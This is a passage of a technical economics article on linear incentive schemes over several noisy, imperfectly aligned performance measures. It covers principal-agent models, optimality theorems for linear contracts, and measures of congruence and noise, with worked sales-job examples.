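# Linear incentive schemes over several noisy and imperfectly aligned performance measures

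## What is a linear incentive scheme over several measures?

A linear incentive scheme is a rule under which one party pays another a fixed sum plus a set amount per unit of one or more performance measures. Piece rates and sales commissions are common examples. Economists call the party who sets the rule the principal and the party who responds to it the agent. The principal wants certain work from the agent but cannot observe it directly, so she ties pay to measures she can observe, which rarely match exactly what she cares about. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies this framework to employees, lawyers, doctors and chief executives, and warns against taking the word "effort" too literally.

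Suppose a salesperson has two tasks, selling and looking after existing customers, which the firm values equally. The firm has two measures of performance, the month's sales and the average rating that customers give afterwards. The sales figure is fairly precise but does not reflect after-care at all. The rating reflects both tasks, because buyers remember an honest sale as well as a quick repair, but it is much less precise. Holmström, who uses a similar job in his lecture, explains that unhappy buyers are more likely to speak up than happy ones, some customers are just having a bad day, and some important ones have no time to answer.

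### The model

Write a for the effort vector, here a₁ units of selling and a₂ units of after-care. The value vector b lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, so effort a is worth b·a = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ to her. Each measure has a sensitivity to each task (how much it rises with one more unit of effort) and some noise, meaning variation that the agent does not control. Some illustrative numbers for the sales job:

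| | Selling | After-care | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm (b) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Sensitivity of the sales figure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity of the customer rating | ½ | 1 | 1.25 |

The two rows of sensitivities form a matrix M, and the measures equal Ma plus noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. In the example the two noises are independent, so Σ has 0.5 and 1.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Pay equals a fixed payment f plus w₁ times the sales figure plus w₂ times the rating. The principal chooses f and the weights w.

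Effort costs the agent ½a·a, which is half of a₁² + a₂². Each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before, and work on one task does not make the other more tiring. The second assumption is strong. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, remarks that most linear models adopt this cost "merely for mathematical convenience". A change of units restores the formula if the tasks differ in cost but do not interact, but the results can change a lot if the tasks compete for the same hours.

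The agent takes the weights as fixed and raises his effort on each task until one more unit costs him as much as it adds to his expected pay. One more unit of selling adds w₁ + ½w₂ to expected pay and has a marginal cost of a₁, so he sets a₁ = w₁ + ½w₂. He chooses after-care in the same way. In general, a = M′w, where M′ is M with its rows and columns swapped. With a weight of ½ on both measures, the salesperson chooses 0.75 units of selling and 0.5 units of after-care.

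Noise does not appear in that choice, since the agent can do nothing about it. It matters because he dislikes risky pay.

### What risk costs

The usual way to put a price on this dislike is exponential utility. Let z be the agent's pay minus his effort cost, and let his utility be −exp(−rz), where r is his risk aversion. If z has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the expected value of exp(−rz) is exp(−rμ + r²v/2). Expected utility is then −exp(−r(μ − rv/2)), which is exactly the utility of receiving μ − rv/2 for certain. That sure sum is the agent's certainty equivalent. Under a linear scheme the variance of pay is w′Σw, so

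certainty equivalent = f + w·Ma − ½a·a − (r/2)w′Σw

or in words, expected pay minus effort cost minus a charge for risk. With independent noises the variance is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂², and doubling every weight quadruples the charge. If the noises move together (a bad month for the whole market might depress both sales and ratings) the variance gains another term, 2w₁w₂ times their covariance.

Exponential utility has one odd property, which is that r does not depend on how rich the agent is. A salesperson on a large salary dislikes a given gamble exactly as much as one on a small salary. As psychology this is doubtful, but it buys a great simplification. The principal in the model does not mind risk, and she expects b·a − f − w·Ma. Add her expected gain to the agent's certainty equivalent and the expected pay cancels:

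surplus = b·a − ½a·a − (r/2)w′Σw

The fixed payment f has dropped out because it only divides the surplus between the two parties, as Holmström and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Both parties want the weights that maximize the total surplus, and they can bargain over f separately.

With r = 1 in the sales job and both weights still at ½, the salesperson's effort is worth 1.25. The effort costs him 0.41 and the risk costs him another 0.22, which leaves a surplus of 0.625. If the firm could observe effort and specify it, it would ask for one unit of each task, and this first-best outcome would have a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. Under the linear scheme, if the salesperson has another offer worth 0.3 to him, the fixed payment f must be about 0.11 for him to accept, and the firm keeps 0.325. If he has no other offer, f can fall to about −0.19,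 so he in effect pays for the job. Limited liability, a rule that pay can never be negative, would prevent this, and the firm could then no longer choose f separately from the weights.

### One task and one measure

The trade-off is easiest to see when selling is the whole job. Let a unit of effort be worth 1 and let the measure equal effort plus noise of variance σ². Let effort cost (c/2)a², where c is the curvature of the cost, or how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive. Under a weight w the agent chooses a = w/c, and the surplus is

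w/c − w²/(2c) − rσ²w²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c − w/c − rσ²w = 0, and therefore

w = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

which is the solution in Holmström's lecture. With r = c = 1 the numbers run as follows:

| Noise variance | Best weight (and effort) | Effort cost | Risk cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
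| 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

With any noise, the optimal weight is below 1. At w = 1 the agent works as hard as he would in the first best, so the value of his last unit of effort just equals its cost. Lowering the weight slightly therefore loses very little value from reduced effort, and the gain from reducing the agent's risk is larger.

In the risk column, the agent bears the same risk cost, 0.08, at a variance of 0.25 as at a variance of 4. When the measure is very noisy, the principal hardly uses it, and most of her loss comes from effort she no longer tries to induce. In the bottom row, missing effort accounts for 0.32 of the 0.4 lost, and risk for only 0.08. The volatility of people's pay therefore reflects only a small part of the damage from a very noisy measure.

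Greater curvature in the cost of effort lowers the best weight, as more noise does. One more unit of weight raises effort by 1/c, so an agent whose cost rises steeply responds little, and the principal would be exposing him to risk for little extra effort. With c = 4 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and effort falls to an eighth of a unit.

### Noise and misalignment

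With two tasks, a measure can have a second fault, unrelated to noise. The salesperson's effort can be plotted as a point on a plane, with selling on the horizontal axis and after-care on the vertical axis. The firm's ideal is the point (1, 1), on the diagonal.

Suppose the firm has only one measure, the amount each customer spends over the next three years. It responds equally to both tasks, with sensitivities (1, 1), but many other things also affect it, and its noise variance is 2. Given a weight of w, the salesperson chooses effort (w, w). The surplus is 2w − w² − w², which is largest at w = ½. At that weight he divides his effort correctly between the tasks but does only half as much of each as the firm would like, and the surplus is 0.5.

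If that measure is replaced with an audited count of units sold, which has sensitivities (1, 0) and no noise, any weight w puts effort at (w, 0), on the bottom edge of the plane. The surplus is w − w²/2, which is highest at a weight of 1. The salesperson then puts full effort into selling and none into after-care, and the surplus is again 0.5.

The two measures lose the same amount of surplus but need different remedies. If the firm halves the noise variance of customer spending, the surplus under that measure rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The audited count is already perfectly precise, so neither more precision nor a less risk-averse salesperson would help. Noise makes rewards expensive to use, while misalignment makes them encourage the wrong effort. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) makes a related distinction between the intensity of effort and its allocation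 across tasks. Budde's comparison of surpluses can be used to test any single measure. The test starts with the best surplus the measure allows when the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0). The gap between that surplus and the first best is due to misalignment, and any further loss from the agent's actual risk aversion is due to noise.

With several measures, correcting misalignment can add risk. Neither the sales figure nor the customer rating alone lines up with what the firm values, but weights of ½ on sales and 1 on the rating would induce exactly one unit of each task. Because the rating is noisy, that scheme imposes a risk cost of 0.69 on the salesperson and leaves a surplus of 0.31, half of what the firm gets from weights of ½ and ½. No pair of weights beats ½ and ½ in this example, so the firm does best to accept a tilt towards selling that it could have corrected.

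Misalignment is a problem even when the agent does not mind risk. The textbook remedy then is to sell him the business, so that he bears the full consequences of his actions. Holmström and Milgrom note that this fails when nobody can observe the principal's benefit well enough to transfer it.

A measure can also reward work that is worth nothing to the principal. Holmström gives the case of a measure that responds equally to two activities when the principal values only the first. He interprets the second as manipulation. With the cost of effort used above, a weight of 1 leads the agent to do one unit of honest work and one unit of manipulation. The value and the cost are both 1, so the surplus is zero. The best weight is ½, which yields only half of the first-best surplus. His real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which judged its branch managers daily on sales goals. As the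 goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

### Where the theory came from

Complaints of this kind predate the model. Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated reprint of a 1975 article, collects examples of reward systems that encourage behaviour other than what the people in charge hope for. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly not when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In the model's terms, the measure responded much less to overpayments than to underpayments.

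The company also chose its weights poorly. Good work could lift an annual raise from 4 to 5 percent, but three absences in six months forfeited the raise entirely, so the company got attendance. Kerr blames such systems partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others.

Boettger and Greer (1994) disagree that this is folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward structure can be a sensible response. The linear model does not settle that dispute, because it assumes a principal who knows exactly what each task is worth to her. But Holmström finds little in Kerr's article about what to do instead, and economic theory, including the linear model, has more to offer there.

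Much of that theory comes from six papers. Holmström's 1979 paper on moral hazard (the problem of hidden effort) showed that an additional measure is worth using if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing measures lack. In 1987, he and Paul Milgrom found conditions under which a linear scheme is the best of all schemes, which gave economists a reason beyond convenience to study it. Their 1991 paper showed that when an agent has several tasks, pay for one can draw effort away from another, sometimes so much that a fixed wage is best even though good measures exist. George Baker's 1992 paper showed that misalignment is enough to justify weak incentives, even without risk aversion. In 1994, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie combined noise and misalignment in a model with several measures, of which the sales job is a small instance. Baker's *Distortion and Risk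 in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) reduced the description of a measure to two parameters, one for its distortion and one for its risk.

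## When is a linear scheme the best possible one?

A firm that can write any pay scheme has no obvious reason to choose a linear one. It could pay a bonus for reaching a target, sack the salesperson after a terrible month, or raise the commission rate as sales grow. In the simplest version of the model, the agent chooses his effort once and the firm then sees one measure with normally distributed noise. James Mirrlees showed in a paper circulated in 1975 and published in 1999 that, in this case, there is a scheme that beats every linear one.

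### Mirrlees's punishment scheme

Suppose that hard work raises the expected sales figure from 0 to 1 and lowers the agent's utility by k, and that the noise variance is 1. The firm pays the agent a fixed wage unless the figure falls below some cutoff, in which case he suffers a punishment just large enough to make him willing to work hard. The table shows what happens as the firm lowers the cutoff.

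| Cutoff | Chance of punishment if he works | Chance if he slacks | Punishment needed | Expected punishment if he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 2.9k | 0.46k |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47k | 0.06k |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000k | 0.009k |

The last column shows the risk for which the firm must compensate a hard-working agent, and this risk shrinks towards zero. With a low enough cutoff and a harsh enough punishment, the firm gets hard work for almost exactly what it would pay if it could observe his effort. By contrast, the best linear scheme in the earlier one-task example yielded only half the first-best surplus at the same noise variance.

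The scheme works because of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a given sales figure under slacking divided by its probability under hard work. Here the ratio at a figure of x is exp(½ − x), which is 1.6 at zero, 33 at −3 and 245 at −5, and rises without limit as x falls. A very low figure is therefore close to proof of slacking, and a hard-working agent almost never produces one. Holmström compares this with bounded noise. If the noise always lies between 0 and 1, a figure below the level of effort the firm asked for can only mean that the agent did less, so the firm can penalize such figures without ever punishing an agent who complied. Normal noise has no bounds, but a low enough figure provides nearly as strong evidence of slacking.

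There is in fact no best scheme in this example. When the agent has two effort levels, the best payment s(x) would have to satisfy

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ(1 − L(x))

where u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, L is the likelihood ratio, and λ and μ are positive constants. As x falls, L grows without limit and the right-hand side turns negative, while the left-hand side is always positive. No scheme can satisfy the equation everywhere. The firm can always improve on its current scheme by making the punishment rarer and harsher, and it never quite reaches the first best.

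Nobody pays people this way. The scheme requires unlimited punishments, and both parties must trust the exact shape of the tail of a probability distribution, which neither will ever observe. Holmström agrees that the example is extremely unrealistic, but he objects to dismissing it and assuming linear pay, because an analysis that assumes a form of pay cannot explain why people use it.

### Holmström and Milgrom's answer

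Mirrlees's agent chooses his effort once, without seeing any results, whereas a real salesperson watches the month's sales come in. While his total is far above the cutoff, he gains almost nothing from another sale, so he can idle and start work only if the total slumps. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model, the agent can likewise adjust his effort as he sees results.

They divide the month into periods. In each period the agent either makes a sale or does not, and his effort sets the probability of a sale. He chooses his effort after seeing everything that has happened so far. His effort has a cost in money, and his utility is exponential. The firm sees the whole record and pays him at the end, by any rule it likes.

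At the start of the last period, the agent is already due some sum W, net of his costs so far. If the last period adds z, his utility is −exp(−r(W + z)), which equals exp(−rW) times −exp(−rz). He can no longer change the first factor, so he ranks his options as he would if W were zero. For any given effort in the last period, the firm therefore has one cheapest pair of payments, s₁ for a sale and s₀ for no sale, and this pair does not depend on earlier sales.

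The firm may have planned to vary those payments with the agent's record. It can do at least as well by keeping the certainty equivalent that each record promised him and using the cheapest pair after all of them. The last period then adds the same amount to each party's position whatever came before, so neither of them needs to consider it when thinking about the period before. That period is now in the position of the last one, and the same pair of payments is best there too. The argument runs back to the first day. After T periods and N sales, the agent receives

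T·s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)·N

which is linear in total sales. It makes no difference when the sales happened.

If a period can end in no sale, a small order or a large one, then by the same reasoning each outcome has its own payment. Pay is then linear in the number of small orders and the number of large ones, though the bonus for an order need not be proportional to its size.

Several measures are easiest to add in the continuous version of the model. As the periods get shorter and the results in each one smaller, the running total becomes a Brownian motion, a path with a steady drift and continual random jitter. With several measures there are several paths. The agent's effort sets their drifts, Ma, and their covariance, Σ, is fixed. At each moment the contract attaches a weight to the next small movement of each path, and the agent responds as he does in the static model. The surplus per unit of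 time is therefore the static surplus, b·a − ½a·a − (r/2)w′Σw. This doesn't depend on the date or past results, so the same weights maximize it throughout, and total pay is a fixed sum plus w times the final readings. The firm could have based pay on any feature of the paths, but it loses nothing by using the linear form that the static model assumed.

The theorem needs all of its assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
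|---|---|
| The agent sees his results as he goes and can react | He chooses once, and Mirrlees's punishment scheme beats any linear one |
| Exponential utility | A good first half changes his appetite for risk, so the best bonus in the second half depends on the first |
| Effort costs money | If effort is a separate hardship, a richer agent needs a larger bonus to do the same work, and his record matters again |
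| All periods are alike | If selling is easier in December, the best bonus varies with the date, and total sales are no longer enough to set pay |
| Effort changes the mean and leaves the noise alone | The variability of the results becomes evidence about effort, and the firm gains by paying on it |
| Pay has no floor | A long enough bad run takes linear pay below any floor, so the firm cannot keep the same bonus throughout |

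Economists disagree about which of these features makes linear pay optimal. Holmström attributes the result to a balance between the choices open to the two parties. In the one-shot model, the agent picks a single number while the firm picks an entire function, so the firm can fine-tune its scheme to every detail. Giving the agent more choices removes that advantage. Carroll (2012), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, disagrees and attributes the result to the model's unchanging structure over time. The proof mostly supports Carroll, since each backward step relies on exponential utility and identical periods. Without them, linear pay would not be optimal even if the agent could react freely. But the theorem also needs the agent to be able to react, because Mirrlees's scheme fails when he can.

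In a passage that Carroll quotes, Holmström and Milgrom suggest that linear rules are popular because they work tolerably well in many circumstances. They add that their model does not make this point as well as they would like, and that perhaps no model could if it gave the principal definite beliefs about everything.

### Agents who can gamble

Linear schemes are robust to one kind of gaming, over the timing of sales. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target has reason to hold sales back once he has passed it, or when he has no hope of reaching it, to get a head start on the next month. A flat commission pays him the same for the next sale however much he has already sold, so he gains nothing by moving it.

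*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) formalizes this in a theorem about gambling. The agent works, sees what his output is likely to be, and can then add any noise that leaves the average unchanged, at no cost. One of the paper's examples is a portfolio manager who moves into riskier shares late in the year. Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 100 for output of at least 100 and nothing below that. An agent whose output is heading for 50 will earn nothing if he doesn't gamble. If he gambles on an even chance of 100 or 0, his expected bonus is 50.

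In general, the agent gambles wherever pay curves upwards. This raises his expected pay to the concave envelope of the scheme, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the scheme and never curves upwards. In the bonus example, the envelope is a straight line from 0 to 100 and flat afterwards. The principal can avoid the gambling by offering the envelope directly, so she only needs to consider schemes that do not curve upwards.

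If the agent is risk-neutral and his pay has a floor, the principal would prefer a pay schedule that curves upward. The highest outputs are the best evidence of effort, so paying only for those would motivate him cheaply. Since she cannot use such a schedule, she chooses the closest available one, which is linear.

The result is weaker when the agent is risk-averse. The best scheme can then make his utility linear in output at low outputs and concave at high ones. If gambling has a cost that rises with its variance, the best scheme is convex, though not quite enough to make him gamble, and it approaches a line as the cost vanishes. Barron and colleagues also show that moving sales between dates is mathematically the same problem as gambling, so the same remedy works for salespeople who shift sales and portfolio managers who gamble.

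Linear schemes can be expensive when pay has a floor. Pay must meet the floor even at the worst output the agent could produce by gambling. If that output is very low, pay for an ordinary result is far above the floor, and the firm spends a lot on it. As the worst possible output falls without limit, the effort that the firm finds worth paying for falls to zero.

Peter Diamond made an earlier version of the argument in 1998. In his model, the agent picks one of two effort levels and can then choose, with no further effort, any distribution of output with the mean for that level. Linear pay is optimal, but when both parties are indifferent to risk, so is any other scheme with the right envelope. Barron and colleagues find that linear pay does better than these alternatives if the principal is even slightly risk-averse, because it insures her better than a curve that bends downwards.

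### A principal who does not know the agent's options

In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent, but the agent may have any others as well. Each action is a probability distribution over output, together with a cost to the agent. The principal judges a scheme by the lowest expected profit it could give her, whatever unknown actions the agent has. Both parties are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

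Suppose the principal knows of only one productive action the agent can take. It costs him 25 and yields output spread evenly between 0 and 200, or 100 on average. If she were sure he had no other alternative to doing nothing, she could offer him a quarter of output, which would just cover his cost, and keep 75 on average. But a quarter share leaves him no net gain, so he would prefer any costless action, unknown to her, that earned him even a little, and her guarantee is zero. With a half share, the known action gives him expected pay of 50, or 25 after his cost. Any action he chooses instead must pay him at least 25 on average, so expected output must be at least 50, and she keeps at least 25.

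The bonus of 100 for output of at least 100 also pays him 50 on average for the option she knows. But he might have a free option that yields 100 slightly more than a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. He would take it, and she would pay him everything it produced.

A share of α guarantees her (1 − α)(100 − 25/α), which is largest when α is one half. For a known option with mean output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)². With several known options, she bases the scheme on the one that gives the largest guarantee.

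Carroll proves that no other scheme of any shape guarantees more. Under any scheme, all the principal knows about the agent's behaviour is a lower bound on his expected pay. To turn it into a lower bound on her own profit, she needs an inequality of the form

output − pay ≥ κ·pay + λ

that holds at every level of output. A separation argument shows that such an inequality lies behind the guarantee of any scheme. Raise pay at each output until the inequality becomes an equality. Pay is now a straight line, the agent is at least as well off, and her guarantee has not fallen. Dropping any constant payment then saves her money without affecting his choices. If each known option except doing nothing could produce any output at all, only a linear scheme attains the best guarantee.

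The result requires a floor on pay, because without one the principal would sell the agent the business. It also requires a wide range of possible hidden options. The principal need only fear one extra option, but the result fails if hidden options must resemble the known ones. If the agent is risk-averse and the principal is not, his utility is linear in her profit, so his pay curves upwards with output.

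With several measures, Carroll's result also requires a known lower bound on how much any option costs the agent. The best scheme is then linear in output and in whatever other measures the bound depends on. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) gives a shorter proof that shows where the weights come from. Suppose the known option above also involves 40 customer visits, and the firm knows that each visit costs the agent at least 0.5. The best scheme pays a quarter of output plus 0.375 per visit, and it guarantees the firm 45 instead of 25. Visits earn the firm nothing in this example, but they have a weight because they are evidence that the agent has borne some cost.

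The proof has a gap that is easy to repair. Peng and Tang drop a term for the pay due when every measure is zero, which is valid only if that pay cannot be negative. They impose this condition for a single outcome but omit it from the extension. Without it there would be no best scheme, because the principal could always subtract a larger constant from the pay.

Peng and Tang's main result qualifies Carroll's more seriously. Ashwin Kambhampati had shown in 2023 that a principal can guarantee herself more by choosing at random between two linear schemes. Peng and Tang find the best random scheme, which is still linear but has a share drawn at random from a particular distribution. In the running example, the share lies between 0 and about 0.62, and the guaranteed average rises from 25 to about 38. In other cases the gain can be larger by any factor. Randomizing helps because no single hidden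 option is the worst one for every share. If the hidden options could depend on the share actually drawn, the principal would gain nothing by randomizing.

### A principal who knows only the averages

Carroll assumes that the principal can pay on output, which is what she values, and so do Peng and Tang. This leaves out the main difficulty with misaligned measures, which is that she cannot observe her benefit. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) includes this difficulty. The agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal pays on a set of signals, one for each task. Her benefit depends on effort and need not be one of the signals. She knows the average signals that each choice of effort produces, but nothing else about their distribution. As before, both parties are indifferent to risk, pay cannot be negative, and she judges a scheme by its worst case.

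The theorem is that for any scheme there is a linear one with at least as good a worst case. With a single bounded signal, the proof is short. It uses the line through what the scheme pays at the lowest and highest readings. The scheme and the line pay the same if the signal takes only those two readings, and the line's performance does not depend on the distribution. With several signals there is no such natural pair of end points, and Zuo's contribution is a way around this problem.

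As a simple example of these steps, suppose there is one task, worth 1 per unit of effort, and effort a has a cost of ½a². The signal lies between 0 and 2, and its average equals a. The firm offers a bonus of 0.4 if the signal reaches 1.

The proof starts from affine pay, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the signals. Average pay then depends only on the average signals, so the agent responds the same way and the firm earns the same amount under every distribution the firm considers possible.

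The concave envelope of the scheme, which also appears in the gambling problem, gives the agent's highest possible expected pay at each effort, under any distribution with the average that effort produces. For the bonus, the envelope rises by 0.4 per unit of effort up to an effort of 1 and is flat after that. In Barron and colleagues' model, the agent reaches the envelope by gambling. In Zuo's model, the envelope gives the expected pay under one of the distributions that the firm has to allow for.

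Zuo then looks for what he calls a self-inducing action, an effort at which a single affine scheme both touches the envelope from above and leads the agent to choose that effort. The effort that maximizes the envelope minus the effort cost always qualifies, because the two have the same slope there. In the example, 0.4a − ½a² is largest at a = 0.4. The line 0.4x meets the bonus scheme at readings of 0 and 1 and is never below it, and an agent who receives 0.4 per unit of signal chooses an effort of 0.4.

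Now suppose that when effort is 0.4, the signal is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The bonus and the line pay the same at both values. No other effort can pay more under the bonus than under the line, so the agent chooses 0.4 under either scheme, and the firm earns 0.24. The firm must guard against this distribution, so the bonus can guarantee no more than 0.24, while the line earns 0.24 under every distribution the firm must guard against. The bonus can do much worse if the signal always equals effort, because reaching 1 would then cost the agent 0.5 and pay him 0.4, so he would do nothing.

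With several signals, the argument is the same except that a plane replaces the line. The last step is to remove the constant. If all the signals can be zero at once, the floor on pay keeps the constant from being negative, so removing it can only save money.

### How large are the weights?

Suppose the principal's benefit is b·a and the agent's effort cost is ½a·a. If the principal puts weights w on the signals, the agent chooses effort a = w and she pays w·a = a·a, which is twice the agent's effort cost. She therefore maximizes b·a − a·a, which gives a = w = b/2. She earns b·b/4, half of the first-best surplus of b·b/2. The agent keeps a quarter of that surplus, net of effort cost, and the remaining quarter is lost.

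The figure of one half assumes that the principal's benefit is linear in effort. Zuo also gives a formula for cases where the benefit flattens out as effort rises. For example, when the benefit grows with the square root of the scale of effort, linear pay earns the principal about 79 percent of the first best.

These weights differ from Holmström and Milgrom's. Their one-task weight, 1/(1 + rcσ²), rises to 1 as the noise disappears, and the loss vanishes. Zuo's weight stays at a half however precise the signal is, because the agent does not mind noise and the weight is held down by the floor on pay. A principal who can charge the agent a fixed fee can recover any overpayment. Under limited liability she cannot, so when she raises a weight she also pays more for effort she was already getting.

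Zuo remarks that his theorem extends to other known relations between effort and average signals. In the sales job, which has two measures, the best weights for the risk-averse salesperson were ½ on sales and ½ on the rating. If the noise never makes either measure negative, the worst-case weights are ¼ on sales and ½ on the rating. The salesperson then does half a unit of each task, and the firm earns 0.5 out of a possible 1.

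The worst-case scheme splits effort correctly but induces too little of it, while the risk-based scheme induces more effort but tilts it towards selling. A firm that cites the worst-case theorems to justify linear pay, and then lowers the weight on a measure because it is noisy, combines two arguments that rest on different assumptions. Only Holmström and Milgrom's argument gives the firm a reason to care about the noise. Zuo's floor on pay also rules out negative weights in linear schemes, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's model allows them.

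### When more knowledge breaks the line

The worst-case theorems depend on the principal guarding against a wide range of possibilities. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, studies a principal who can rule some of them out. She employs several people who do the same job separately, and she knows that they have the same options, that their results are independent, and that none of them can affect another's output. She does not know all of their options, and she has to offer everyone the same scheme. The best worst-case scheme is then never affine, and it makes each person's pay depend on someone else's results.

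In Kambhampati's example, a firm has two agents, and each agent's success is worth 1. Hard work always succeeds and costs the agent 0.25, but both agents may also have one cheaper, less reliable method that is hidden from the firm. If the firm pays 0.5 for each success, the worst case is a free method that succeeds just over half the time. Both agents switch to it, and the firm earns 0.25 from each. If the firm instead pays each agent 0.5 only when both succeed, an agent whose partner works hard faces the same incentive, so the worst case is the same hidden method. But when both agents use that method, each success earns a bonus only half the time, and the firm's profit rises to 0.375 per agent.

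With many hidden methods, pure team pay encourages the agents to undercut each other, so that they work less and less. Kambhampati proves that some bonus for joint success still beats the best individual scheme, for any number of agents and for output that varies in degree.

For teams, however, two results favour linear schemes. Tianjiao Dai and Juuso Toikka found in 2022 that pay linear in the team's output is best when the principal considers any interaction among the agents possible, including one agent damaging a colleague's results. In Zuo's version, a single output requires everyone's contribution, and the agents themselves do not know its distribution. If any agent's scheme is not affine, then nobody working is the only equilibrium that holds under every distribution.

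The difference is whether one person can affect another's results. Kambhampati points to a 2003 study by Rees, Zax and Herries of over 3,500 sales workers at a telephone company. The workers took their calls individually, yet the company paid most of them by a nonlinear formula that rose with both their own revenue and their group's. That fits his theory, although workers in the same group also exchange tips, and a firm might reward group revenue to encourage this.

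## How much is one noisy, partly congruent measure worth?

A firm that has settled on linear pay must still decide what to pay on, and how much. Suppose it can use only one measure, with sensitivities m and noise variance σ², and its salesperson dislikes risk in the way Holmström and Milgrom assume. Given a weight of w, he chooses effort a = wm. This effort is worth w(m·b) to the firm and costs him ½w²(m·m), while the risk costs him ½rσ²w². The surplus is therefore

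w(m·b) − ½w²(m·m + rσ²)

Its derivative is zero when m·b = w(m·m + rσ²), so the best weight is

w = m·b/(m·m + rσ²)

and substituting this back gives

surplus = ½(m·b)²/(m·m + rσ²)

In the sales job, the customer rating has sensitivities (½, 1) and a noise variance of 1.25. With r = 1, its best weight when used alone is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which yields a surplus of 0.45. The sales figure, used alone, has a best weight of 0.67 but yields a surplus of only 0.33. A firm that can use only one of them should pick the rating, even though its noise variance is two and a half times as large.

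Feltham and Xie derived these formulas in 1994. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off between Insurance and Well-Allocated Effort* (Schnedler, 2006) explains that their model took linear pay, exponential utility and normal noise from Klaus Spremann's 1987 single-task model and added several tasks, following Holmström and Milgrom.

### Three factors

The surplus depends on how much is at stake, which way the measure points and how noisy it is. Multiplying and dividing the formula by m·m and b·b separates these:

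surplus = ½b·b × (m·b)²/((m·m)(b·b)) × 1/(1 + rσ²/m·m)

The term ½b·b is the first-best surplus. The middle term, the measure's congruence, is the squared cosine of the angle between m and b. The last term, the noise factor, falls from 1 towards 0 as risk aversion or noise increases. It depends on the noise only through m·m/σ², the measure's signal-to-noise ratio.

The squared cosine comes from the distance between b, the firm's ideal effort, and the closest effort the measure can induce. Ignoring risk, the surplus from effort a is ½b·b minus half the squared distance between a and b. A single measure can only move the agent along the line through the origin in the direction of m, so the best achievable effort is the point on that line closest to b. If the angle between m and b is θ, the remaining distance is the length of b times sin θ, so misalignment destroys a fraction sin²θ of the first-best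 surplus and leaves cos²θ. Small errors of direction therefore lose little surplus. An angle of 10 degrees loses 3 percent, 30 degrees loses a quarter, and 45 degrees loses half.

Noise then keeps the agent from reaching the best point on the line. It reduces the weight on the rating from 1.2 to 0.6, so he does half as much of each task. The surplus also halves, because the noise factor multiplies both effort and surplus.

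Baker used the cosine itself as his index of congruence. Budde squared it to get a share of the surplus, and he derived the product above by comparing surpluses with and without each fault. A measure at 45 degrees, for example, has a cosine of 0.71 but can deliver only half the first-best surplus. Squaring also correctly handles measures that fall when work is good. A count of complaints with sensitivities (−1, −1) has a cosine of −1 with the firm's values, but with a negative weight it is as useful as an equally precise count of compliments.

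For the four measures met so far in the sales job, with r = 1 and a first-best surplus of 1, the factors are:

| Measure | Sensitivities | Noise variance | Congruence | Noise factor | Surplus | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year customer spending | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Audited count of units sold | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Customer rating | (½, 1) | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
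| Sales figure | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Customer spending and the audited count tie because rσ²/m·m equals 1 for customer spending, which makes its noise factor a half. If the salesperson were twice as averse to risk, spending would yield only 0.33 and the audited count would be the better measure. In general, a noiseless measure with a squared cosine of q ties with a perfectly congruent one when rσ²/m·m = (1 − q)/q for the congruent measure. This ratio is 0.11 when q is 0.9, and 9 when q is 0.1. A perfectly congruent measure must therefore be very precise to improve on a noiseless one that is nearly congruent, but it can be very noisy and still improve on one that is badly misaligned.

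Because the factors multiply, precision is worth most on a congruent measure. Removing all the noise from the rating would add 0.45 to the surplus, but removing it from the sales figure would add only 0.17. Likewise, congruence is worth more on a precise measure. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, imagine a firm that can pay to replace its measure with one at a smaller angle. If the firm replaced the sales figure with a fully congruent measure of the same signal-to-noise ratio, the surplus would rise by 0.33. If both measures had four times the noise variance, the gain would be half that.

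### Missing work, useless work and harmful work

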